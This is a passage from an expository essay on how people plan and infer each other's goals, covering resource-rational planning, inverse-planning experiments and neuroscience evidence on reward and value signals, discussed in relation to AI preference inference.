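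In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves that were not used to fit it. With 25 empty squares, a random guess would be right 4% of the time. Van Opheusden and colleagues also compared their model with 22 alternatives and found that it needed the pattern scores, the search and the oversights to predict people's moves well. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) trains neural networks on a very large set of games to estimate how much the model could improve.

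Another 30 people played five sessions, and their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by about 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players did not get better at scoring positions. With practice, 1,000 users of a mobile app also planned more deeply, but they got better at scoring positions too, perhaps because they had started from a lower level. Gobet and Waters (2023) see the study as a contribution to an old debate about whether experts search further ahead or mostly recognise patterns (*Searching for answers*).

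The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, more than players themselves report. This is partly because the model's search stops at a random point, so it often continues after the choice is settled. The estimate is therefore useful for comparing players, but it probably overstates how many moves they clearly picture.

Planning depth also varies within a person. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, players with more time planned further ahead but did not play better, perhaps because they also overlooked more. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) uses puzzles in which people collect gems on a grid. Some can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others require planning up to eight gems ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compares the expert model, which searches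 about five moves deep, with a simpler model of people who are new to a game.

A designer could include all this by giving each person a separate planning depth for every game, time limit and level of experience. But every new situation would add parameters, and the model would not predict how far someone looks ahead in an untested one.

### Value minus the cost of thinking

Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. It is the main hope for a compact model of human planning, because it might replace a long list of biases with one principle. In its simplest form, a person uses the planning strategy h that maximises

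E[V(h) − C(h)],

where V(h) is the value of the plan that the strategy produces, C(h) is the cost of the thinking it requires, and E is the average over the problems the person faces. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* applies this idea to planning and introduces a task that makes some of the thinking visible.

In a later version of the task, participants move a spider three steps through a web. Each location hides a reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10, all equally likely. To see a reward before moving, a participant must click the location and wait three seconds. Each click represents a step of thought, and the wait gives participants one reason to click less.

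Suppose someone has revealed every reward on one route and all but the last reward on another. Before they click to reveal it, the last reward has an expected value of zero.

| Value of the complete route | Value of the other route so far | Average gain from revealing the last reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, revealing the last reward helps only if it is 10, which would make the other route better by 5. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is 1.25. If a click costs the equivalent of 1, the person should click in the first two rows and stop in the others. In the third row, they abandon a route that has started badly, which is a form of pruning. In the last row, they stop because they have found a route that is good enough. Both behaviours follow from the cost of a click, whereas a list of biases would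 include them as two separate rules.

The researchers compared the resource-rational model with 48 others that combined familiar rules of thumb, such as always exploring the most promising route first. The resource-rational model has one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, plus a few that describe random errors. The rule-based models have three to nine adjustable numbers. Over four experiments, people's clicks roughly matched the resource-rational model, and people changed their strategy when the structure of the rewards changed. No single rule of thumb fitted their behaviour as broadly. But the model did not explain why people were too inclined to look at locations in the order they would visit them.

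The clicks were essential to this result. There were only eight possible sequences of moves, but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks. A system that infers preferences usually sees only the moves, which reveal very little about how the person chose them.

The same principle may explain how people divide a task into parts. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation planning takes without making the result much worse. They showed that this idea justifies several existing rules for choosing subgoals, and tested it on 806 people using 30 randomly chosen maps. If they are right, a system could predict some of a person's routines from the layout of the problem, instead of needing a list of them as Cundy and Filan's algorithm did.

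### Leaving things out of the plan

People can also save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the situation. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a theory called value-guided construal, in which a person first decides which details to include and then plans as if nothing else existed. The paper questions the usual assumption that people have a complete picture and save effort only in how they search for a plan.

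Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, write the value of a simplified picture C as

V(plan made using C) − (number of objects in C).

The first term is how well the plan would work in the real world, including everything the person left out. In the paper's example, a driver wants to overtake a slow car. Another car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked at the side of the road. Suppose that overtaking safely is worth 10, and that a driver who ignores the car in the passing lane can expect −20 because of the risk of a crash.

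| What the driver includes | Value of the resulting plan | Value after subtracting the cost of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Slow car | −20 | −21 |
| Slow car and car in the passing lane | 10 | 8 |
| All three cars | 10 | 7 |

The driver should include two cars and ignore the parked one. This formula has no adjustable numbers if the designer assumes that each object takes one unit of attention. But the designer still has to decide what counts as an object, and whether a lorry takes more attention than a traffic cone.

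### Whether the complexity comes back

The general objection to resource rationality is that the objective does not specify how heavily to penalise thinking or which mental steps are possible. A researcher completely free to choose both could make any behaviour look rational by assuming an extremely large penalty for every strategy except the one the person used. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward function, because the assumed penalties would then contain the whole description of the person's behaviour.

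Less extreme versions of the problem come up in practice. If people adjusted their planning to each task, they should have pruned less when Huys and colleagues set up the task so that pruning led to worse results. Stopping after a large loss may work well enough in everyday life that inventing a better rule for a short experiment is not worth the effort, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any bias. The tendency to click in the order of travel is a similar case. The researchers suggested that it reflects further mental limits that nobody has yet identified, and each limit they add makes the description longer.

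The best reply is that the costs and mental steps should stay the same when the task changes, so that the theory can make predictions that turn out to be wrong. The theory did well on this test in the click task, where people changed strategy with the rewards roughly as the model predicted. Players also looked further ahead when they had more time, which is encouraging. Van Opheusden and colleagues tried a related test of their board-game model, which is not resource-rational. With parameters fitted to people's games, the model correctly predicted 58.6% of their choices between two moves, compared with 50% for guessing. A harder test would use one set of costs to predict how the same person plays a board game, plans a journey and shops.

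So far the reply works best within a single task. The click experiments also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers designed the mental steps by turning them into clicks. Outside the laboratory, someone has to list the possible steps. That list is part of the model of the human and could be long, even if the objective takes only one line of code.

Resource rationality also involves a normative assumption, that people fall short of their goals because thinking takes effort. Even someone who accepts this can find it hard to tell how much effort thinking takes a person and how much that person values the goal. Suppose a shopper buys a friend the first acceptable present they see. They may find shopping exhausting, or they may not care much about the present. An observer who sees only when the shopper stops can learn how the effort compares with the value of a better present, but can't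 measure either separately, much as an observer using the Boltzmann formula can infer only the product of β and the difference in reward. Offering the shopper a short list of good presents at different prices would help, because they could then show how much they care without having to search.

### Inferring limits from behaviour

Researchers have begun to use these models to infer people's cognitive limits from their behaviour. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation people use. Banerjee and colleagues infer what drivers tend to ignore. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) look for tasks that reveal these limits.

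| Test | What the system infers | What it takes as given | Are goals and limits inferred together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | The value of each exit and how far people search | People's rule of thumb for judging positions | Yes, for simulated people |
| Jacob and colleagues, colour game | How far speakers reason, then which colour they mean | The correct colours in the training games | No, one after the other |
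| Jacob and colleagues, chess | How far players search | That players want to win | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues, driving | Which objects drivers tend to notice or ignore | The rewards | No |
| Dubey and colleagues, click task | How far people look ahead and how much they remember | The rewards and the cost of a click | No |

#### Computation budgets

Jacob and colleagues illustrate their idea with a person looking for stars in a maze. The person prefers the orange star when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though that route isn't any longer. A limited search can explain the change, but a Boltzmann model can't, because the true value of each action is the same in both cases. If limited search is the cause, a hint to turn right at the start would help the person reach the star they prefer.

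In their model, each person has a distribution over budgets b, and the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) · P(a | s, R, b),

where R is the reward function and the sum runs over all budgets. The calculation is fast for any planning method that can stop at any time and give its best answer so far. A single search to a depth of 20 also produces the answers for every smaller budget along the way.

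Jacob and colleagues tested whether the method could recover rewards and budgets together in simulated mazes with five exits. The simulated people searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. This is a problem for preference inference, where the rewards matter most. The test also favoured the method, because the simulated people planned exactly as it assumed.

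The colour game used records of real people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is how many rounds of reasoning the speaker does about how the listener will understand the words. In 948 games, the method inferred that the weakest pairs used words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes thought about how the other person would interpret them. But estimating budgets hardly improved predictions of which colour a speaker meant. Accuracy was 84.0% with budgets estimated by skill, 83.9% with a Boltzmann-style model and 83.3% with a model that treated every description as literal. It fell to 82.7% when budgets were estimated by the difficulty of the game instead.

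In chess, the method inferred that stronger players search more, and that people search more against stronger opponents and when they have more time to move. These estimates of search are plausible, but they improved predictions only slightly, to 44.2% of moves from 42.1% for a network that imitated players without search. The researchers trained one network to value positions, using about six million moves, and then held those values fixed while estimating how much players search. The chess result is therefore evidence about how much people search when they all have the same goal.

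#### Attention

Banerjee and colleagues extend value-guided construal with a bias for each type of object. Someone who learned to drive in a warm place might be inclined to ignore ice. The probability that a driver uses a simplified picture C is proportional to

exp(value of C + bias for C),

so a bias can make a driver overlook something that a good plan would include.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and gave the system the correct rewards. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but had trouble with parked cars. Hitting a parked car reduced a driver's reward by 100 and also prevented the driver from getting the reward of 100 for reaching the destination. The biases ranged only from −50 to 50, so drivers usually noticed a parked car in their way whatever their bias. Behaviour in ordinary conditions may therefore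 reveal little about some of the limits that would matter most in an emergency.

They also tested what happens when a standard IRL algorithm observes a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave the algorithm most of the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's discount factor and randomness. It still did not reproduce the behaviour. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the algorithm's model of the driver predicted more erratic driving that mostly crossed the first patch.

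An unrestricted reward function could have matched the driver's behaviour, but it would have treated ice as something the driver wanted. A car that used those rewards would steer towards ice, whereas a car that used the attention model could warn the driver about it.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested their method in a realistic simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. It recovered each simulated driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. They leave two harder problems for later work: testing the method on human drivers and inferring rewards and attention together.

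#### Choosing tasks that reveal limits

Dubey and colleagues simulated people doing the click task. Each looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five rewards they had revealed. The researchers then measured how well a system could identify which of these six combinations a simulated person had, in tasks of different depths.

When the task had only two levels, all six kinds of people behaved almost identically, so the system was right 17% of the time, the same as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 65% with three levels, 80% with four and 88% with five. Deeper tasks gave more information overall, but shallower ones often gave more per click, so a researcher with limited time might prefer several small tasks to one large one.

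Dubey and colleagues also report that the two-level task correctly identified everyone of one type, those who looked one step ahead and remembered two rewards. They take this as evidence that small tasks can reveal simple strategies. A more likely explanation is that the system gave the same answer for everyone. Always naming that type would produce its overall score of one in six, and the task provided almost no information about anyone's type.

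Small tasks may still be useful for learning what people want. Someone who can see every consequence at once doesn't need to plan, so planning limits have little effect on their choice. A system could learn a person's preferences from easy problems and then use harder ones to infer their limits, as in the example of the two stars. This assumes that people want the same things when a problem becomes difficult. A choice in the harder problem cannot confirm that assumption, because someone who chooses the blue star may have failed to find a route to the orange one or may have come to prefer the blue one.

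## How people infer each other's goals

People constantly work out what others want, usually from very little behaviour, and they often agree. If a stranger runs towards a stop as a bus pulls in, nearly everyone watching will think the stranger wants to catch the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that observers who agree must share some assumptions about how wants lead to actions. Those assumptions amount to a model of human planning that works well enough for daily life, and psychologists have tried to find out how complex it is. Their main theory is inverse planning, in which an observer infers a person's goals and beliefs by finding those that would make a planner act as the person did.

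### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the theory with short animations of a dot moving around a grid with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The researchers told 16 people that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. They paused the animations partway and asked how likely each goal was. In some animations the wall had a gap, which made B quicker to reach. When an alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for B.

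The model assumes that every step has a cost and that aliens choose their steps by the Boltzmann formula. It then uses Bayes' rule to reason back to the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In the simplest version, the alien keeps the same goal throughout.

That version goes wrong when an alien changes direction. Suppose an alien has a 90% chance of going round the wall if it is heading for A, and a 2% chance if it is heading for B. Once past the wall, it has a 90% chance of turning towards B if it is heading for B, and a 2% chance if it is heading for A. An observer sees the alien go round the wall and then turn towards B. If its goal can't have changed, this path has a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 under either goal, so the observer should be undecided. If there was a 10% chance that the alien switched goals after passing the wall, the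 observer should be 86% sure that it is now heading for B. Real observers also switched to B quickly in such cases.

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the model in three experiments. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to the same place up to four times, then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

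| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The alien may plan a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A model can allow for changing goals or planned stops by adding only one adjustable number for each, the probability that it occurs. But neither addition was enough to explain the results of all three experiments, so a full model also needs a way to choose which kind of goal to consider.

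The rule in the last row involves hardly any planning, yet its correlation was close to the best version's in the first two experiments. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence for inverse planning unless simpler rules do clearly worse. The rule mainly failed when the alien's latest step was equally consistent with goals A and B. People still thought A was nearly twice as likely if the alien had gone round the wall earlier, so they were using the whole path.

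In the third experiment, an observer could explain any path perfectly by adding enough planned stops, but the model gives complicated goals a lower initial probability. It infers a stop only when the detour is large or the alien keeps making it from different starting points, and people did the same. Favouring simple goals can separate good explanations from bad ones here because the researchers had already fixed the planner, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when the planner is also unknown.

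### Beliefs as well as wants

The aliens could see the whole maze, but people often act on incomplete or false beliefs. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied this with stories about food trucks. In one, a student sees a Korean truck but walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although no such truck appeared.

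In the model, a person sees whatever is in their line of sight, updates their beliefs, and weighs the food they expect to find against the effort of walking. The researchers compared the model's inferences with the judgements of 16 people in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food someone liked but couldn't see the food carts, and had to infer where the carts were from the person's route.

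| Model | What the person wants | What they believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules based only on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at predicting what people thought the student wanted. A model in which the student already knows where the trucks are cannot explain why he walked to the far side of the building and back.

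The researchers fitted only one number in the full model, β, to people's judgements. The movement rules needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, and they matched the full model only for beliefs. But the researchers also supplied much of the information the full model relied on, including the map, the lines of sight, the list of possible trucks and the assumption that the student's tastes stay the same.

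The model also predicts people's judgements about wants in less detail than its fit of 0.91 suggests. The 73 scenarios fall into seven basic types, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking behind the building and coming back. People's judgements hardly varied within a type, and the model did not predict the small differences.

### Effort and what infants assume

Infants seem to make some of the same assumptions. In their first year, they expect simple moving shapes to take efficient routes to a goal. Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether infants can also work out which of two goals someone prefers from the effort that person makes to reach each one (*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, 2017). In the videos, a red ball decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a cartoon character (MIT, *How badly do you want something*).

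The ball reached both of its goals equally often, so counting its visits would not reveal a preference, but the effort it made for each goal could. Suppose the ball will climb a wall that takes 5 units of effort to reach a blue character. To reach a yellow one, it will climb a wall that takes 2 units but turns back at the higher wall. Blue must then be worth at least 5 units of effort to the ball, and yellow between 2 and 5. The infants expected the ball to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. This held when the researchers varied the height of the obstacle, its width or the steepness of a slope, which suggests that the infants were responding to something more general than height.

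Jara-Ettinger (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposes that everyday psychology rests on this kind of reasoning, in which people assume that others choose whatever gives them the greatest reward after subtracting the cost. The rule is short, and infants apply it before they can talk, which is some evidence that the core of the human model is compact. However, ten-month-olds have already spent most of their waking lives watching people act, so their success does not show how much of the rule they had to learn.

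*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies the same rule to more complicated goals. It models how people recognise that one person is trying to help or obstruct another, such as someone climbing a hill. Observers may also have to decide what kind of planner they are watching. Baker and colleagues told people that the dots were intelligent, but *Mental inference* (Burger and Jara-Ettinger) models how people infer whether something has a mind like an adult's, a baby's or an animal's.

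### Plans that fail

These models explain mistakes about the world as false beliefs, but otherwise treat errors as random slips by someone who plans well. Many real mistakes fit neither description. Suppose someone playing a puzzle game has one key and wants a gem behind a distant door. They use the key on a nearer door that looks like a shortcut, and now they can't reach the gem. If the gem is worth 4 and β is 2, the Boltzmann formula gives this mistake a probability of about 1 in 3,000. A noisy-rational observer would conclude that the player had not wanted the gem. A human observer who saw the player stop, go back and look for another key would probably conclude that the player did want it.

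*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) instead assumes a planner that searches for a limited time, carries out part of its plan, and then plans again. Such a planner can easily use the key too early, so the mistake is no longer strong evidence that the agent doesn't want the gem. The paper's algorithm inferred goals more accurately than IRL methods, including from failed plans.

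Alanqary and colleagues (2021) compared a model of this kind with human judgements in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, using a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and a block-stacking task. Their model allows a person to confuse the goal with a similar one, plan badly, or slip while carrying out a good plan. It matched observers' judgements better than the alternatives they tested. Each kind of mistake takes little code to describe, but the modeller has to think of it and estimate how often it happens.

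### Sharing a burrito

What an action reveals can also depend on the relationship between the people involved. If two people take bites from the same burrito, most observers will guess that they are close. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, capture this by adding discomfort to the planner's costs. The value of an action to a pair of people is

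w₁ × desire × satisfaction − w₂ × effort − w₃ × risk × (1 − I)ᵞ.

Satisfaction is how much the action gives them what they want, and risk is how much it exposes them to each other, for example through saliva or secrets. I is their intimacy, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort.

Suppose eating the burrito is worth 3 to the pair, and sharing bites subtracts 3 for colleagues because of the discomfort but nothing for a couple. They could also fetch a knife and divide the burrito, or walk away, which is worth 0. With β = 1, an observer who starts out undecided and sees them share bites should conclude the following.

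| Where the knife is | Chance that a couple would share bites | Chance that colleagues would | Probability that they are a couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby (effort 0.5) | 60% | 7% | 90% |
| Far away (effort 3) | 91% | 33% | 73% |

Sharing bites is weaker evidence of intimacy when the knife is far away, because the effort of fetching it gives colleagues a reason to share too. People's judgements followed the same pattern. They also took sharing as stronger evidence that the food was very desirable when they knew that the two people had a formal relationship.

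To use the formula, an observer needs to know what else the pair could have done and how awkward or tiring each option would be. In the earlier experiments, the researchers specified these by hand. Chen and colleagues instead used Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For each story, the model usually listed two to four alternative actions, and it scored every action for satisfaction, effort and risk. Chen and colleagues then applied the fixed formula to these scores to infer what the story left out.

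In six experiments with 1,554 people, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's average judgements ranged from 0.987 to 0.991, close to the limit set by the variation in people's answers. A model without discomfort could not explain the effect of relationships. Weights fitted to stories about food also predicted judgements about sharing earbuds, beds and secrets, with a correlation of 0.977. These correlations are based on averages over many people and stories, so they are weaker evidence about any one observer. The researchers added a refinement after examining the model's errors, and they did not check the language model's scores against people's own ratings.

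The study suggests that the human model can have a very small structure even when it uses an enormous amount of knowledge. The formula has four adjustable numbers, and a few more describe how observers respond, but the language model is about as large as Centaur. Much of what the language model contains is probably irrelevant to burritos and earbuds, but no one can predict which parts a system will need if it has to interpret any situation.

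### Whether observers are right

A short program that judged people as other people do could supply some of the necessary normative assumptions. It would also count against Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture, because if a page of code can reproduce human judgements about rationality, sensible accounts of a person may need little extra information. But most of the evidence comes from characters who act fairly sensibly. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues left out five of their 78 scenarios because they were inconsistent with rational behaviour, and people are likely to disagree most about what someone wants in cases like those.

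These experiments also don't show that observers correctly infer what other people want. The aliens, the student and the couple with the burrito are fictional, so they have no real preferences to compare with the observers' inferences.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people may judge others accurately in simple physical tasks, such as walking to food, but assume too much rationality elsewhere. They think this could explain why people find demonstrations of irrational choice so surprising. An observer who makes this mistake might conclude that someone with no pension savings doesn't care about old age, much as the computer that assumed optimal planning inferred that Alice didn't care about her paper.

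Observers can also overlook the constraints on other people's choices. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The attribution of attitudes*, asked students to read essays about Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought of him. Even when the students knew that the writers had not chosen their side, they judged those who had defended Castro to be more favourable to him. Observers who share this tendency can agree on a wrong judgement.

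Culture also affects these judgements, as Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians showed. Chen and colleagues studied only people in the United States, and note that eating from a communal dish or discussing salaries is ordinary in some communities even between people who are not close. Suppose the pair with the burrito come from such a community, and colleagues' discomfort at sharing bites is only 0.5. With the knife nearby, the probability that they are a couple then falls from 90% to 56%. Chen and colleagues suggest that discomfort may work the same way everywhere, while the riskiness of particular actions varies. If so, the same formula could apply across cultures, with different scores for each.

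Medical decisions offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare an observer's guess with what the person says they want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which people predicted which treatments a patient would want if the patient became unable to decide. The predictions matched the patients' answers 68% of the time. People did no better when the patient had picked them for the role or discussed treatment with them beforehand. A system that reproduced their judgements perfectly would get about a third of these predictions wrong.

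## Evidence from the brain and the genome

Neuroscientists can record some of what happens inside the brain, whereas patients' relatives, psychologists and learning algorithms have to infer preferences from outside the person. If the brain stored rewards in one place and made plans from them in another, the designer of a learning algorithm could copy that division instead of assuming one. Researchers have found brain signals, mostly in monkeys and rodents, that closely track reward and value, but they disagree about whether the brain has a single reward function and a separate, single planner.

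### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known candidate for a reward signal is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. In the theory of temporal difference learning, an animal estimates how much reward V(s) to expect from each state s, and corrects its estimates using the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has moved to, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose juice is worth 1 and follows a tone half the time. Once the animal has learned this, the tone has a value of 0.5, so the error is +0.5 when the juice arrives and −0.5 when it doesn't. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount how recordings from dopamine neurons turned out to look strikingly like these errors. They call the resulting hypothesis one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, although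 it has its critics.

Even a perfect record of someone's dopamine prediction errors would leave open much of what behaviour leaves open about their rewards, although r appears in the formula. In the office example, a reward function could add 9 for walking in and subtract 10 for whatever the person did next, without changing their behaviour. Someone with those rewards would learn to assign a value 10 lower to being in the office. When they walk in, the extra 9 cancels the discounted drop of 0.9 × 10, and they already expect the later loss of 10, so their prediction errors are the same as before the change. The errors would differ only while the person was still learning, and to use that difference an observer would have to know what the person had expected at the start.

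Dopamine also carries information about things other than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. In another experiment, mice chose between two options whose payoffs depended on a hidden state that switched at random. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports that dopamine release fitted models in which the mice kept updating their probability for the hidden state. An observer would therefore need to know an animal's beliefs to infer anything about its rewards from its dopamine.

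A 2025 study of mice, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describes a type of prediction error that reinforces whatever the animal does. Suppose a mouse turns left 70% of the time when it hears a certain sound. When it turns left again, the error is 0.3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the tendency grows to 73%, whether or not the turn earned a reward. The study found that a mouse cannot learn to seek reward from these errors, but that they help to stabilise a response it has begun to learn from reward prediction errors. The commuter who takes the motorway out of habit may have formed that habit in a similar way.

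### Neurons that track the value of an offer

Dopamine errors help an animal learn, but it may use something else to choose. Most research on choice has concentrated on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, grape must be worth three times as much to it per drop. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and a third group tracked which juice it chose.

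Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, then reported that the neurons' responses to a juice did not depend on what else was offered. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) points out that this would help keep choices consistent, so that a monkey that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Studies of people have looked for a common scale on which the brain values many kinds of goods. To map where the brain values different types of reward, Levy and Glimcher (2011, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*) had hungry and thirsty people make risky choices. Their meta-analysis, *The root of all value* (2012), identified part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, as the main area that represents value on a common scale. Even *Incomparability and Incommensurability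 in Choice*, a critique of the common scale, accepts that activity in this area has tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

One experiment links neurons to economic theory more directly. Suppose a monkey prefers a large drink to a medium one and a medium drink to a small one. Expected utility theory implies that the monkey values some gamble between the large and small drinks exactly as much as the medium drink. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) found such points of indifference in two macaques, using only gambles. Neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, responded equally to options that the monkeys valued equally, even in a task where they made no choice.

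These are correlations, and the evidence that the signals cause choices is mixed. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can change what a monkey chooses, and *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* treats this as a causal link. But another study reports that *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or switching off the region has had conflicting effects, and that several other areas carry value signals.

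Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can do without the orbitofrontal cortex when they have directly experienced the value of the options. They describe an alternative theory that the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their value. If this theory is right, the best-studied "value" region belongs more to the planner than to the reward function.

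### Whether the brain stores values at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reject the usual interpretation of these signals as economic value, meaning a single number for an item's worth, on a scale shared by all goods and independent of the alternatives. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers, but doubt that it usually does. Valuable things also attract attention, cause surprise and make an animal move more vigorously, so a neuron that responds to any of these will appear to track value.

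The brain has been compared to a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Sites differ in about twenty ways that matter, such as size and shelter from the wind, but each scout checks only three or four and judges them poorly. Scouts that like a site recruit others, and the swarm settles on a site mainly because those recruits bring in still more scouts. The scouts' signals correlate with the quality of each site, although no bee works out a site's full value.

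Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons measure value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as one offer of 0.1 ml, even when the monkey has never seen the two together. They knew of nobody who had tried this. A 2025 study of people, *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, examines a related question about bundles of goods and calls earlier evidence for a single value signal in such cases inconclusive.

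They propose instead that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an actor-critic algorithm, a critic predicts rewards and computes the errors in its predictions, and an actor uses those errors to make actions more or less likely. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After long training, the actor's weights may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. An observer could not tell from these weights that the fourth action was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

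People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one. They tended to pick the losing option, presumably because it had been the better choice in its original pair. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that they preferred losing money to winning it.

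Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that even these algorithms need a common scale while they are learning. The actor adjusts its weights using totals of different kinds of reward, such as food and safety, although the finished policy doesn't contain these totals. Sripada also argues that people use value to decide which rule of thumb to follow, even if they then apply the rule without valuing the options. He concedes that choices made this way are an exception to the simplest version of his view, and that much of his evidence is still disputed.

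The reply about learning seems right, and it suggests that a reward function may be easier to find in the signals that train behaviour than in the moment of choice. This makes the observer's task harder, because a policy learned years ago may reflect rewards the person no longer cares about, and an observer who arrives after the learning sees only the policy.

*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) supports part of Hayden and Niv's case. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of arriving. A separate coloured bar showed each feature, so the researchers could tell which feature a monkey was considering from where it looked. Of 322 neurons, only about 10% at any moment tracked both features of the chosen drink together, while 20–30% tracked a single feature.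 When a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness, neurons that fired more if that drink was sweeter tended to fire less if the other drink was sweeter.

A model that adds sweetness and probability also fitted the monkeys' choices better than one that multiplies the two. Suppose one drink has a sweetness of 5 and a probability of 1, on scales from 1 to 5, and another has 3 for each. With equal weights, adding gives both drinks a score of 6. Multiplying, as expected utility theory requires, gives 5 and 9. An observer who assumed multiplication would misjudge how much these monkeys care about sweetness.

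Comparing options feature by feature still requires some way of trading sweetness against probability, and Perkins and Rich allow that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may compare whole values. Other researchers continue to find whole values in the orbitofrontal cortex. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) concluded that this region contributes to comparing them. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the comparison in mice to one layer of the region. They report that their account of the layers does not depend on assuming that each neuron carries a single variable.

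### Signals that change with the alternatives

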